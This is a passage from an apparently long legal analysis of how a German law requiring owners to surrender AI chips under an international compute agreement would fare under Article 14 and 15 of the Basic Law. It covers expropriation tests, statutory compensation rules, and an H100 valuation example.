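Requiring owners to surrender chips to a state agency for destruction is an expropriation under the wording of the test, because the owner loses title, the state gains it through the same act, and the purpose is public. The chips also differ from the property in the Constitutional Court's examples of things the state may take without wanting them. Their owners bought them lawfully and, unlike owners of proceeds of crime, were entitled to keep their market value. Article 14(3) is meant to restrain the temptation to take useful property, and that temptation lasts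 until the agency has destroyed the chips, because until then it holds working hardware that other public bodies would want.

The security Germany would gain by delivering and destroying the chips is not enough to make their surrender an expropriation. Owners could also argue that the state is using the chips for its security, much as it uses a plot of land for a railway, because Germany would meet its own obligations and obtain the same restraint from other countries. But Germany would get the same benefit if the owners destroyed their chips at home under supervision, and that is not an expropriation under the test.

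The opposing view starts from the confiscation of criminal proceeds, where the state receives title without expropriating anyone, because it has no inherent interest in the object. An agency that must destroy every chip it receives has even less interest in the chips, since the state can at least spend confiscated money. On this view, the transfer of title is only a technical step towards destruction. It would be odd if a company's constitutional position depended on whether its chips were destroyed on its own premises or at a federal depot.

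This comparison has a weakness, because confiscation responds to an offence. The Court's broader explanation was that something is usually wrong with property that the state takes without wanting it, and it is arguable whether anything is wrong with a lawfully bought chip. Parliament could say that large amounts of computing capacity are dangerous because someone could use them to build superintelligence. Lege's approach, which considers whether the reason for the interference lies in the thing itself, would then point towards a determination of content and limits, as it does for the rabid dog.

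But the analogy with the dog is imperfect, because the danger from chips depends on how many are used together and for what. Under the draft, the same H100 may stay in a small unmonitored cluster, and large clusters may keep running under supervision. Owners would cite this to argue that their chips are not dangerous in themselves. If parliament went further than the draft and ordered destruction, it would have to explain why monitoring was not enough. This objection bears more directly on whether destruction is proportionate than on whether it is an expropriation, but a court that was not convinced of the danger would also find it harder to treat the chips as burdensome property.

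The argument that this is not an expropriation seems somewhat stronger, provided that the law requires prompt destruction and forbids the agency to use, lend or sell the chips. The confiscation precedent shows that a formal transfer of title is not enough for an expropriation, and the Court tied the acquisition requirement to property that the state wants. If the agency could postpone destruction indefinitely or keep some chips for research, the stronger argument would be that it had acquired them.

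A drafter can reduce the doubt by giving the agency only custody of the chip and leaving title with the owner until the chip is destroyed. The state then does not acquire the chip in form or in substance. If there is a good reason for title to pass on delivery, it would be safer to treat the measure as an expropriation and fix the compensation in the statute, because the taking would be void if it turned out to be an expropriation and the statute had not done so.

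### Why Article 15 fits badly

Parliament could not avoid compensation by using Article 15 of the Basic Law, which lets it socialise means of production, because that article has its own linking clause. Courts have hardly interpreted Article 15. *Entschädigung für enteignetes oder vergesellschaftetes Vermögen aus völkerrechtlicher Sicht* (2020), by the federal parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), found no constitutional case law on it, so questions about compensation under it were still academic.

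AI chips may not even count as means of production. The closest recent discussion is about a framework law that Berlin's government was considering for socialising housing, energy and water companies. A legal opinion for the city's finance department, summarised in the Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen's *Vergesellschaftungsrahmengesetz* (2025), concludes that industrial plants and energy or water works probably qualify. Housing is disputed, partly because services do not fall under Article 15 as readily as the production of goods. There is a good case that chips controlling a factory are means of production. A data centre that rents out computing time or runs a chatbot mainly sells services, so its status could be doubtful.

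The bigger problem is that neither destroying nor monitoring chips fits the purpose of socialisation, which changes who controls an asset and who benefits from it but normally keeps the asset producing. Destroyed chips cannot be run in common. Monitoring mostly restricts what the owners may compute and leaves them in business, so their profits remain private.

According to the opinion for the Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen, owners must receive compensation even for forms of socialisation in which they formally keep their legal position. A company whose chips are monitored in a state-supervised facility might argue that they have been socialised in this way. The argument would be weak if supervisors only blocked prohibited training, but much stronger if the state decided which tasks the chips performed and directed the proceeds to public purposes.

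Article 15 could therefore suit a different law, one that had a public enterprise take over Germany's large clusters and run permitted AI services for the general benefit. Even then, the opinion would allow socialisation only in extreme situations, as a last resort. The draft agreement would make it hard to show that socialisation was a last resort, because it lets private owners keep chips and relies on monitoring them.

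## What the statute must say about compensation

A chip surrender law that transfers, or might transfer, chips to the state must include a compensation rule that satisfies the linking clause. The Basic Law requires the law to specify the "nature and extent" of compensation but does not explain the phrase. The Constitutional Court explained it in its 1968 judgment on Hamburg's flood dikes.

### Type and extent

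After the storm flood of 1962, Hamburg wanted to rebuild its dikes quickly. A statute of 1964 converted more than 500 hectares of dike land into a special form of public ownership. About 212 hectares of it had belonged to private owners, and the statute itself set the compensation for most of them. Several owners complained that parliament had no authority to fix the amount, because the Basic Law left that to the administration.

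According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht, parliament must decide both the "type" and the "extent" of compensation. For the type, it must decide whether owners receive money or something else of value, such as rights or replacement land. For the extent, it must choose the bases of valuation and the relevant standards, so that the authorities only have to establish the facts and calculate the amount.

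In a chip surrender law, the type of compensation might be money or, say, computing time in a public data centre. The standard is harder to choose. A used chip has a resale price, a replacement cost, a depreciated book value and a value to the business that runs it, and these can differ widely. If the statute promised only "appropriate" compensation, the agency would have to pick one of them, which is hard to reconcile with the judgment. If the statute named the resale price, the agency would only have to find out the chip's model, its condition and what buyers pay for it.

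The Court also inferred from the sentence in Article 14(3) about balancing interests that Parliament must design a compensation rule that can take account of the interests on both sides. A rule that ignored large differences between the things taken would fail this test, even if it was clear.

The linking clause does not require parliament to know the total cost. According to the explanatory notes to a 2022 bill amending the Energy Security Act, published by the Bundestag, the budget could make no provision for interventions in the gas supply because nobody could foresee when they would happen or how much they would cost. Legislators can therefore comply with the clause and still vote without a cost figure, though they can see that the state will owe compensation and how an authority will calculate it.

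### An abstract standard or a fixed rate

Most expropriation statutes set an abstract standard, such as market value, which the authority applies to each case. The Court considered this the normal method for land, because plots usually differ in quality and possible use. Hamburg applied this method to dike land that the owner had lawfully used for more than growing grass. Those owners received the market value if they applied for it.

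For the rest, the statute fixed a rate of 1 mark or 0.75 marks per square metre, which the authority only had to multiply by the area. The owners objected that this made their right to challenge the amount in court meaningless, since a judge could no longer consider what the land was worth.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht agreed that a judge could check only whether the "calculation" was correct, but saw nothing unconstitutional in that. Owners could still go to court, though parliament had made the standard so concrete that there was little left to dispute. According to the judgment, the Basic Law requires an abstract standard only where fair compensation depends on differences between individual cases. If the things taken do not differ significantly in the factors that determine their value, parliament may set one rate for all of them.

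The dike land met this condition. All of it served flood protection and was under the same restrictions, and the owners could use it only for grass. There were two rates because some owners had held only a limited form of ownership that Hamburg's old law provided for dikes. Some owners argued that their plots were suitable for building. The Court replied that old dike law had allowed building only in exceptional cases, and that if a plot was building land, the authority could probably apply the market-value rule by analogy. The fixed rate was easier to defend because the statute also contained an abstract standard for unusual plots.

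The Constitutional Court still gives owners some protection against the rate itself. In the same judgment, it examined whether Hamburg's rates were high enough and approved them. Its review is coarser than that of an ordinary court applying an abstract standard, which can hear a valuer and raise the payment for one owner. The Constitutional Court asks whether parliament stayed within the limits of fair balancing. A fixed rate is also riskier for the state, because a valuation error under an abstract standard costs it some money in one case, whereas an unconstitutionally low rate invalidates the whole statute, including the power to take the property.

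Chips suit a fixed rate better than most land does. Two new chips of the same model are nearly interchangeable, so a price list by model and age should satisfy the Court's condition. A single rate per H100-equivalent would be much riskier, because that unit measures computing capacity, while buyers also care about memory, power consumption and remaining life. Several old chips may together match the capacity of one H100 but be worth much less.

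The other difficulty with a price list is that it can go out of date. Hardly anyone traded dike land, but the market price of a chip may move a lot between the vote in parliament and the day of delivery, especially if small owners have up to two years to register their hardware. Parliament could write a monthly reduction into the list or order the agency to use published prices from a named source. Letting a ministry set the rates as it sees fit would be legally unsafe, because the administration would then choose the basis of valuation.

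Hamburg's combination looks like the best model for chips. The statute would set a fixed rate for standard hardware and allow individual valuation on request for equipment that does not fit the list.

### Salvatory clauses

Some statutes require compensation without specifying what is to be compensated. On 24 August 1965 the Federal Republic enacted several "security acts", which let the government secure supplies for defence. Section 15 of the Economic Security Act, which Weyreuther quotes in its 1968 version, provides that if a measure under the act or under a regulation based on it "constitutes an expropriation, compensation in money is to be paid". Section 19 of the Water Security Act, another of the 1965 acts, has the same sentence. It is still in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Wassersicherstellungsgesetz* (1965), the official text as last amended in June 2020.

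German lawyers call such a provision a salvatory clause, because it is meant to save the statute if the statute turns out to expropriate somebody. The constitutional lawyer Fritz Ossenbühl called such clauses "blank formulas". They were common, and in 1980 Weyreuther listed further examples from state laws on hunting, fishing, roads, forests, water and historic monuments.

The clause in the security acts requires compensation in money and sets the standard as the price usually paid in business for a comparable service. If there is no comparable service or no usual price, the authority must weigh the interests of the public and those affected. That fallback only repeats the Basic Law, so it leaves the authority without a standard in the cases that are hardest to value.

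The larger gap is that the clause applies "if" a measure is an expropriation but doesn't specify which measures are. Parliament votes without deciding this, and an official or a judge has to work it out afterwards.

Weyreuther considers salvatory clauses unconstitutional, arguing that they defeat both the warning function and the linking function of the linking clause. He compares the linking clause with Article 80 of the Basic Law, under which parliament may let the government issue regulations only if the statute is reasonably specific about what they may contain. The linking clause likewise requires the statute to contain substantive rules on compensation.

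A clause that promises "compensation if this is an expropriation" fails to warn parliament, because a legislator can vote for it without asking whether the law expropriates anyone. The same sentence would fit into a law on forests or a law on AI chips, so its presence shows only that the ministry's drafters were cautious. Parliament also cannot weigh owners' interests fairly when it has not identified what they might lose. The clause formally serves the linking function by putting a power to take and a promise to pay into one statute. But the promise depends on a legal question that the statute leaves open, so owners still need a lawsuit to learn whether the state owes them anything.

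The main defence of salvatory clauses is that parliament cannot foresee every expropriating effect of a law. This was a serious argument in 1980, when the threshold theory still made expropriations hard to predict. Parliament might not have dared to pass a law that would be invalid unless it described every such case.

Weyreuther takes the problem seriously but rejects attempts to soften the clause, such as the proposal to apply it only to effects that parliament could foresee. He calls these attempts *Entgiftung*, or "detoxification", and sees salvatory clauses as another example. He wants statutes to describe the events that trigger compensation in more substantive terms.

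The defence has become much weaker since then because the concept of expropriation has narrowed. Drafters may not be able to predict how heavily a restriction will burden a particular owner, but they can nearly always tell whether their bill allows the state to acquire something. Few doubtful cases remain, but the surrender of chips for destruction is one of them.

### How the courts reinterpreted the clauses

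The Federal Court of Justice at first accepted a salvatory clause as a sufficient basis for compensation, in BGHZ 99, 24, a 1986 decision about a protected monument. The court had a wide concept of expropriation, so without such clauses many laws on monuments and nature conservation would have expropriated owners without a valid compensation rule.

The Federal Administrative Court took a different approach in its 1990 Serriesteich decision (BVerwGE 84, 361). It held that a salvatory clause in a conservation law did not meet the requirements of the linking clause. But it regarded the restriction on the land as a determination of content and limits, not an expropriation, so the linking clause did not apply. The court could therefore keep the provision as a promise of settlement for owners whom the restriction burdened too heavily. Rozek describes this change as a "mutation" of salvatory clauses.

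The same court confirmed the approach on 24 June 1993 in BVerwGE 94, 1. A man had bought land in Bavaria six days before a nature conservation regulation restricted its use. He applied for expropriation proceedings and asked for compensation. According to *Besprechung zu* (Rossi, 2017), a commentary on the judgment, the court held that the regulation only determined the content and limits of his property. He did not get a settlement either, since he could reasonably be expected to accept the restriction. He had owned the land for less than a week, and even the old rules had not given him a full right to use it for leisure.

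Rossi sees the judgment as the Federal Administrative Court's final departure from the idea that a measure's severity makes it an expropriation. The old criteria of how severely the measure affects the owner and whether the owner could rely on the earlier law now help determine whether a settlement is due.

The Federal Court of Justice came to accept this reading in the 1990s. In Rozek's account, it first approved clauses "enriched" with further detail (BGHZ 121, 328 and BGHZ 123, 242) and then even "naked" ones without it (BGHZ 126, 379). Rozek accepts that courts may read a clause as a settlement rule even if the legislators who wrote it did not have that in mind. But he thinks the court went too far, because parliament must still specify when a settlement is due and what it consists of.

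This is the more convincing position. The reinterpretation was a sensible way to rescue old conservation laws, whose drafters had a different concept of expropriation. It is harder to justify for a new law, since its drafters know the difference. Later case law also became stricter about settlements, above all in the 1999 decision on historic monuments. In *Der gesetzliche Biotoptypschutz*, Brambring (2003) examined state laws that protect natural habitats and found them unconstitutional because they lacked adequate settlement rules. Among other things, the laws neglected the owner's prior interest in keeping the property usable and did not regulate the procedure.

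Under the case law, a salvatory clause, which promises compensation if a measure is an expropriation, now works mainly for measures that are not expropriations and does not help with actual ones. If a chip surrender law transferred title to the state and a salvatory clause was its only provision on compensation, a court could not save the law by reading the clause as a settlement rule, because the law would take property and not just restrict its use.

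Where it is disputed whether a measure is an expropriation, it is better to tie payment to an event than to a legal category. The statute could provide that anyone who delivers a chip to the agency receives a stated price. Owners would then know what they are owed without knowing whether the delivery is an expropriation. If a court later decides that it is, the statute already contains the compensation rule, and if not, the payment can serve as a settlement. The drawback is that the state may sometimes pay when the constitution does not require it.

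Recent legislation on energy supply shows that parliament can be specific about compensation when it knows what the state will take. The Energy Security Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *EnSiG*, 2025) has a general section on compensation, another on hardship payments, and section 11a, which deals only with compensation for expropriated stocks of stored gas.

### Referring to another act

Strictly read, the linking clause requires the statute that permits the expropriation to regulate compensation itself. The Constitutional Court relaxed this somewhat in a decision of 10 May 1977 (BVerfGE 45, 297), where it read the federal Passenger Transport Act together with a state's expropriation law. Weyreuther cites the decision as a loosening of the rule that expropriation and compensation belong in the same act. A drafter who does not want to write complete valuation and procedural rules for chips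 can therefore refer to another act, provided that the two acts together settle the type and extent of compensation.

The Water Security Act contains two such references, and the one in section 19 is much more precise. For fixing the amount of compensation and for limitation periods, section 19 refers to sections 34, 49 to 63 and 65 of the Federal Requisitioning Act, and it specifies which authority replaces the one named there. Section 20 covers landowners who have permanently lost the use of their land to the public water supply and want the municipality to take the land itself. It refers to all of the Land Procurement Act's provisions on expropriation and compensation, with only two adjustments, one of which is that the owner's demand replaces the usual application.

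A reference to another act must be precise enough to serve the purposes of the linking clause. Legislators and owners who read the two texts together should be able to see how the state will pay and by what standard. Citing section numbers is the safest way to achieve this. A reference to a whole chapter is probably enough if the chapter contains only one standard. A reference to "the general principles of expropriation law" would not be enough, because courts would again have to supply the standard.

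German expropriation law has never had a uniform set of compensation rules that such a phrase could refer to. In 1958 the members of parliament Huth, Höcherl and Matthes described the confusion of the time in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Entschädigung für die Enteignung von Grundstücken*. A Prussian act of 1874 covered land for industry and transport, a federal act covered land for housing, and ministerial guidelines covered land for the occupying forces. Owners of equally valuable neighbouring plots received different sums, and the state could sometimes choose between several acts for the same plot.

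A bill that never became law would have created a single compensation law for land, covering both existing and future expropriation statutes. This would have been tidier, but it would have fitted poorly with the linking clause. Later legislators could have authorised an expropriation without mentioning payment, because the general act would have covered it automatically. The bill's first section was also conditional, like a salvatory clause, because it applied whenever an intervention met the definition of expropriation. An express reference in each new statute avoids this problem, because legislators have to vote on it.

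Even a precise reference to another act can fail if that act's rules do not suit chips. Rules on land deal with mortgages, replacement plots and the value of a location. If a chip surrender law ordered the agency to apply them "correspondingly", the agency would have to invent much of the standard. If the law referred to the expropriation laws of the sixteen states, compensation for the same chip might be higher in Bavaria than in Berlin. A federal act that already covers movable goods is a better source, and the chip law can add its own rules on price.

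The drafter should also decide whether to refer to the other act as it stands today or as later amended. Referring to the amended version keeps the law up to date, but parliament might then change the compensation for chips while thinking only about land or vehicles.

### A checklist for the compensation rule

The dike judgment expressly requires parliament to settle the form of payment and the standard. The valuation date is arguably part of the standard, as it can change the amount considerably. The debtor and the procedure seem less central. Huth and colleagues left both to other laws, although they meant their bill to regulate the type and extent of compensation. Owners will still go to court over such points if the statute omits them, so a drafter should settle all seven.

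- Form of payment: The bill by Huth and colleagues provided for a single cash payment, with replacement land on request if the owner's livelihood depended on it and land was available on reasonable terms. If a chip surrender law offers computing time as an alternative, it should also fix how much computing time a chip is worth.

- Standard: The statute should name a measure that an authority can apply, such as the price in ordinary trade or a rate for each model. It should also state whether owners can claim for consequential losses, such as the cost of keeping a business running.

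- Valuation date: There are really two dates, one for the condition of the property and one for the price level. The 1958 bill used prices at the time the authority fixed the compensation or, if someone challenged the amount, at the time of the court's decision. This protects landowners when prices rise. For chips that lose value quickly, a long lawsuit would shrink the payment, so the day of delivery is probably a better date for both.

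- Debtor: Under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's text of the Water Security Act, the beneficiary named in the order pays. If the order names nobody, the federation pays, and it is also liable if the owner cannot collect from the beneficiary. According to the notes published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the 2022 energy bill made beneficiaries pay only if they had agreed to the expropriation beforehand. If the chips go to an international body, owners may find it difficult to sue, so the federation should owe the money.

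- Due date: Huth and colleagues wanted the state to pay before it carried out the expropriation, with interest from the final transfer of possession. If 120 days are too short to value every cluster, the statute could provide for an advance and a later correction.

- Procedure: Hamburg's authority had to seek an agreement with the owner first and could fix the amount only if that failed. The statute also has to deal with people other than the owner. Under the 1958 bill, a mortgage lender's claim attached to the compensation, while tenants received their own. Chips can also be leased or serve as security for a loan, and the agency needs to know whom to pay.

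- Court: Disputes over the amount of compensation for an expropriation go to the ordinary courts, and the 1958 bill gave the parties three months to sue. The position was less clear for settlements. Rossi reports that the Federal Administrative Court sent such claims to the administrative courts, while the Federal Court of Justice wanted them in the civil courts. A law that provides for both kinds of payment should name the court for each.

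## How much must be paid

Parliament chooses the standard for compensation, but Article 14(3) requires it to strike a fair balance between the public interest and the interests of those affected. The drafter of a chip surrender law has to know how far below the chips' market price the payment may fall. This is harder to determine if the law, or the agreement behind it, has lowered that price.

### The fair-balance standard

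In its 1968 dike judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht held that compensation should reconcile the owner's interests with the public's. The public interest could therefore reduce the payment, which the Weimar courts had refused to allow.

The Federal Constitutional Court concluded that a rigid standard based only on market value is foreign to the Basic Law. Depending on the circumstances, parliament may compensate owners for the full value of what the state takes or for less. It may, and sometimes must, consider the particular situation of the property and the conditions of the time, so that the payment is fair at the moment of expropriation.

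The Court also held that compensation at market value always satisfies the Basic Law, so a cautious drafter can safely choose it. The Court did not set a minimum percentage for lower compensation, so the best guide to what it would accept is what it approved in the Hamburg case.

### Why Hamburg's low rates stood

Hamburg's two rates were 0.75 and 1 mark per square metre. Even at the higher rate, all 212 hectares of private land would have cost only about 2.1 million marks. The owners complained that the rates were far below market value. They said that Hamburg's finance authorities had paid more for dike land usable only as grassland, and that earlier owners had spent a lot on building the dikes.

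The Bundesverfassungsgericht refused to base the compensation on prices that buyers had paid for a few plots. The existing restrictions made the land hard to sell, and the authorities could limit even the permitted uses to keep the dikes safe. The land's economic value lay almost entirely in its grass. The owners admitted that the grass mattered only in times of crisis, and many saw cutting it as a tiresome part of maintaining the dike.

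Hamburg also let the owners keep using the land as before, and they could still lease it out. They lost title but kept most of the small benefit they had drawn from the land, at least until flood protection required otherwise.

The case is weaker support for low compensation than the Court's general statements suggest. The Court did not work out a market value for the grass strips, so nobody can tell from the judgment whether it approved a discount, or how large. It also did not have to decide how much parliament may deduct from the price of a valuable, freely traded asset. Still, the Court included the power to pay less than market value in the judgment's official headnotes, so a drafter can't dismiss it as a passing remark.

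AI chips are in almost the opposite position to the dike land. Their owners bought them without any such restrictions, can sell them and earn money with them, and could do neither after handing them over.

### Market value as the usual rule

In practice, German statutes rarely use the freedom that the Constitutional Court gave parliament. Under section 95 of the *Federal Building Code (Baugesetzbuch, BauGB)*, the usual model, the authority bases compensation for the lost right on current market value. *Die Behandlung der sogenannten unverdienten Wertsteigerungen bei der Enteignungsentschädigung* (Bauer 1975) traces this approach to the Prussian Expropriation Act of 1874, long before the Basic Law.

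The *Bayerisches Gesetz über die entschädigungspflichtige Enteignung (BayEG)* (1978), Bavaria's expropriation act, defines market value as the price obtainable in ordinary business, given the property's qualities, condition and location. Unusual or personal circumstances do not count, so an owner receives no less for being desperate to sell and no more for being fond of the property.

These laws are mostly about land, but the standard also works for movables. The *Thüringer Enteignungsgesetz (ThürEG)* (1994) extends most of its compensation rules to movables if another statute provides for expropriating them under the ThürEG. A chip is arguably easier to value than a house because many others like it exist.

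The civil courts also treat market value as the norm. The Federal Court of Justice says compensation should, at least in principle, enable the owner to obtain something equivalent. Equality is a good argument for this. An expropriated owner gives up property for a purpose that benefits everyone, and if the state pays only half its value, that owner contributes the other half on top of the taxes everyone pays. Market value also gives the authority a figure it can check, and without it "balancing" might mean little more than choosing an amount that suits the state's budget.

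Paying less is easiest to defend when part of the value did not come from the owner's money or work. If the state had subsidised 40 per cent of a company's chips, parliament could reasonably deduct a corresponding share. It could also decline to pay a price that reflects a brief shortage, such as the H100's. According to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, used H100s traded for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, although new ones sold for $25,000 to $40,000. Paying the average price over several months would be a moderate way to deal with such a peak.

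The total cost is a weaker reason for a discount. Any large expropriation is expensive, so if cost were enough, owners would have less protection the more the state took. The danger of advanced AI does not justify a general discount either, because it mainly explains why the state may take the chips. It might justify a discount for chips that the owner had used illegally.

Scholars disagree similarly about compensation under Article 15, which allows socialisation. According to the Bundestag's research service, some want it to follow market value there too, while others think parliament may pay less because the aim is to run the property for the common good. This debate doesn't help much in drafting a chip surrender law, which would probably not be a socialisation.

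Companies that might lose property want the statute to set compensation at market value. The Lobbyregister's *Anpassung Entschädigungsregelung im EnSiG* (2024) records that the German subsidiary of Equinor, a Norwegian energy company, called the compensation rule in section 11 of the Energy Security Act inadequate. The subsidiary wanted the current market price and clear rules on which authority handles the payment and when. Chip owners would probably ask for the same.

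Paying owners well below market value for chips they bought lawfully with their own money would be a considerable legal risk, because a rate that is too low invalidates the whole statute.

### What goes into the payment

The price of the thing taken is usually the largest part of the compensation. Under section 96 of the *Federal Building Code (Baugesetzbuch, BauGB)*, owners can also claim for certain consequential losses that the price does not already cover. These include moving costs, a fall in the value of property they keep, and losses to their business. The authority sets the amount for these losses by fairly balancing the interests involved.

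Compensation for business losses is capped at the cost of using another plot in the same way. The owner can recover the cost of starting again elsewhere, but not years of lost profit. For chips, the equivalent cap would be the cost of moving the work to other hardware. Such hardware may be hard to find, as SemiAnalysis reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that customers had already booked all capacity coming online until August or September. If the law prohibited the work altogether, no replacement would be lawful, so the statute would need a different cap, such as the owner's fixed costs for a set number of months.

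A data centre without its chips still has racks, cooling and a large power connection, some of which may be useless to other customers. In the dike case, some owners complained that the conversion reduced the value of their neighbouring plots. The Bundesverfassungsgericht noted that expropriation laws often provide compensation for this, but accepted a law without it because nothing had physically changed. A state that empties a server hall could not rely on that reasoning. For servers and cables, the drafter could borrow from section 92 of the building code, which lets owners demand that the state also take accessories they can no longer put to economic use.

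The authority deducts from the compensation any financial gain that the expropriation brings the owner. If the agency gave a company free computing time in return for its chips, it would have to deduct the value of that time. It should not deduct the company's share of the safety that the agreement brings everyone, because this is not a gain to the company's property, and other people receive it without giving anything up. Owners also receive less if they are partly to blame for a loss, for example because they ignored a warning to back up their data.

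Interest covers the time between the loss and the payment. The *Bayerisches Gesetz über die entschädigungspflichtige Enteignung (BayEG)* sets it at two percentage points above the statutory base rate, starting on the day the owner loses the use of the property. The 2004 version of Thuringia's act set a fixed rate of 6 per cent a year. At that rate, a six-month delay in paying for chips worth $20 million would add $600,000.

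The valuation date can matter much more than the interest. Under the building code, if the state takes possession early, the authority values the property in its condition on that day, but at the prices of the day on which it decides the case. This does little harm to landowners when prices are stable. If prices rise while the state is responsible for a delay in payment, the Federal Court of Justice can use a later date, so that the owner can still afford an equivalent property.

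Falling prices cause the opposite problem. Suppose an agency collects chips worth $20 million in January and decides on the payment in December, after their price has fallen by 20 per cent. At December prices, the owner would receive $16 million. A year's interest at 6 per cent adds $960,000, leaving the owner about $3 million short of the chips' value on the day of delivery. The owner could not have sold or used the chips in the meantime, which is a strong reason to use the price level on the day of delivery.

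### Leaving out the effects of the taking itself

The price of property may change once owners and buyers expect an expropriation. For example, few people want to buy a chip that the state will collect in three months. Section 95 of the *Federal Building Code (Baugesetzbuch, BauGB)* therefore requires the authority to ignore changes in value caused by the imminent expropriation. The authority estimates what the property would have been worth if nobody had expected the state to take it.

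An earlier form of this rule mainly protected the state. Under the Prussian act of 1874, owners could not claim any increase in their land's value that came only from the new railway or road for which the state was taking it. The modern wording also covers decreases, so it protects owners from a fall in price that the state has caused.

An agreement could realistically push chip prices down or up. If it ended most uses, prices would collapse. If it stopped the production of new chips but let monitored data centres keep running, existing chips could become scarce and more expensive. In that case the state, rather than the owner, would want the authority to leave out the increase.

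Under the building code, the authority also ignores unusual contracts that seem designed to raise the payment, and improvements that the owner makes without official permission after the procedure has begun. If the owner could have avoided expropriation by accepting a reasonable offer, later rises in value do not count either. A chip agency could therefore limit what it pays by making reasonable purchase offers early.

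It is hard to say when an international agreement starts to affect chip prices. They might react when parliament debates the law, when Germany signs, or when newspapers first report serious talks between the United States and China. A reference date before the first official announcement is easy to prove but may be somewhat late. If a year passes between that date and delivery, the authority should subtract the value the chips would have lost anyway through age and competition from newer models.

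That ordinary loss is hard to predict. According to SemiAnalysis, most people in the industry expected rental prices for the H100 and H200 to fall considerably as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived, but the rental market recovered. A formula that assumed a steep monthly decline would have underpaid the owners. Prices in countries outside the agreement could be a better guide, though they would be less useful if most large markets joined.

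### An example with 1,000 GPUs

Suppose a German company bought 1,000 H100s in mid-2025 and has to hand them over 18 months later. The website If Anyone Builds It gives a mid-2025 price of around $500,000 for 16 H100s. That is about $31,250 per chip, near the middle of Philpot's range for new ones. The company would have paid about $31.3 million.

Book value depends on the depreciation period chosen. SemiAnalysis reports that cloud companies used six years and that financial analysts criticised them for it. Over six years, straight-line depreciation leaves three quarters of the price after 18 months. The table also shows a four-year period.

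Stewart's *Why a Used H100 Holds Value Better Than New Consumer GPUs* gives a resale price of $18,000 to $22,000 in 2026. The hardware site that published it earns money from some of its links, so the figure is good enough for an illustration but not for a statute. The price after a ban is purely an assumption, set at 10 per cent of the middle of that range to represent a ban so broad that hardly any buyer could still run the chips.

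| Basis of valuation | Per chip | 1,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase price in mid-2025 | $31,250 | $31.3 million |
| Purchase price less depreciation over six years | $23,438 | $23.4 million |
| Purchase price less depreciation over four years | $19,531 | $19.5 million |
| Resale price before the treaty was announced | $18,000–22,000 | $18–22 million |
| Resale price after a use ban (assumed) | $2,000 | $2 million |

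German expropriation law best supports setting compensation at the chips' resale price before the announcement, adjusted for ordinary ageing up to the day of delivery. That price corresponds to market value and excludes the effect of the taking. The original purchase price does not itself determine the compensation. A company that paid $50,000 per chip during the 2024 shortage would receive the same amount per chip as one that paid $25,000 for chips in the same condition.

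Book value is less suitable, even though it is close to the resale price in this example. It depends on what the owner paid and the depreciation period the owner chose, so two companies could receive different sums for identical chips. The Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted Hamburg's two rates because they reflected different rights in the land, but different depreciation periods do not reflect different rights in the chips. Parliament could perhaps use book value as a minimum for owners who cannot find a comparable sale.

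### Banning the use first

The gap between $20 million and $2 million would give the treasury a strong reason to act in two steps. Parliament would first ban private owners from running the chips, which is normally a determination of content and limits. A few months later, the state would take the chips and pay their remaining value.

The argument for this has some merit. What an owner may lawfully do with a thing affects its market value, and in the dike case the Bundesverfassungsgericht held that a plot on which the law forbids building does not count as building land. If some owners keep their banned chips and receive nothing, it also seems unequal to pay others the full earlier price just because the state collected theirs.

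When an earlier restriction already makes a later expropriation sufficiently certain, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treats the two as one process and values the property as it was before the restriction. German lawyers call this the advance effect (*Vorwirkung*) of an expropriation. Hamburg's restrictions on dike land, by contrast, came from ordinances of 1862 and 1889. They protected the dikes whether or not the city ever acquired the land, and parliament had not introduced them shortly before the expropriation to make the land cheaper.

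A ban on using the chips in January and their surrender in May, both under the same agreement, would almost certainly count as a single process. The state should therefore pay what the chips were worth before the ban. Splitting the measures between two statutes should not change this, because otherwise parliament could reduce the compensation for nearly anything by banning its use first.

The answer may differ if the ban is justified independently and no expropriation is planned. Suppose that parliament prohibits certain chips for safety reasons, the owners store them for three years, and a new government then decides to take them for public research. Compensation based on the chips' reduced value would be defensible, because they lost value for a reason unrelated to the taking. The owners might still have a claim to a settlement for the ban, as the nuclear operators did for some of their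 losses. Parliament could also use a settlement to address the unequal treatment of owners who keep their banned chips.

A rule in the Federal Building Code (*Baugesetzbuch*, BauGB) could serve as a model for cases in between. If the authorities could order a building's demolition without compensation, but only after a certain period, an expropriated owner receives a share of its value proportional to the time left in that period. By the same method, a company that had to surrender $20 million worth of chips 6 months into a valid 24-month phase-out would receive 18/24 of their value, or $15 million. This works only if the phase-out would have been constitutional without any payment, which is doubtful for expensive chips with several years of life left.

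Bans in other countries are probably the most difficult part. If the United States and China stopped most AI training, the world price of an H100 would fall even if Germany did nothing. The government could argue that the German expropriation did not cause this fall. Owners would reply that Germany negotiated and joined the agreement behind the bans, so they are all part of one plan. Their argument is stronger if Germany helped bring about the agreement than if it joined years later, after the market had collapsed. German courts have had little reason to consider this, because land has no world price. The statute should therefore state whether the authority is to disregard the effects of the whole agreement or only those of the German law.

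### Would a fixed rate per model be fair?

The 1968 condition for a fixed rate is that the things taken do not differ significantly in what determines their value. The H100 prices above come fairly close to meeting it. A rate of $20,000 would differ from any price in that range by at most $2,000 per chip, or $2 million for 1,000 chips. The Court did not say what percentage difference is significant, but about 10 per cent is easier to defend than 30 or 40.

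Prices for the older A100 vary much more. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, found refurbished cards with 40 gigabytes of memory at about $7,800, while a commenter on Reddit reported used ones at $2,000 to $4,000. If parliament set a single rate of $5,000, the owner of a refurbished card could lose more than a third of its value, and the owner of a worn one might receive more than twice its value. The Reddit comment is poor evidence, and Laurent warns that the published figures are asking prices, which vary with condition and form factor and do not establish a market-wide discount.

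A price list by model and age would be too coarse. It should also distinguish chips by memory, form factor and condition, and the ministry should base its draft on completed sales rather than advertised prices. Chips in categories with too few sales would need to be valued individually.

Parliament could also set each rate near the top of the price range. Market value always satisfies Article 14(3), so owners who receive at least that much would have little basis for complaining that the rate ignores differences between their chips. For the 1,000 H100s, a rate of $22,000 would cost $2 million more than one of $20,000. The state might recover some of this by avoiding valuations and lawsuits, and a court would be much less likely to strike down the whole law because of the rate.

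## Taking by statute or by order

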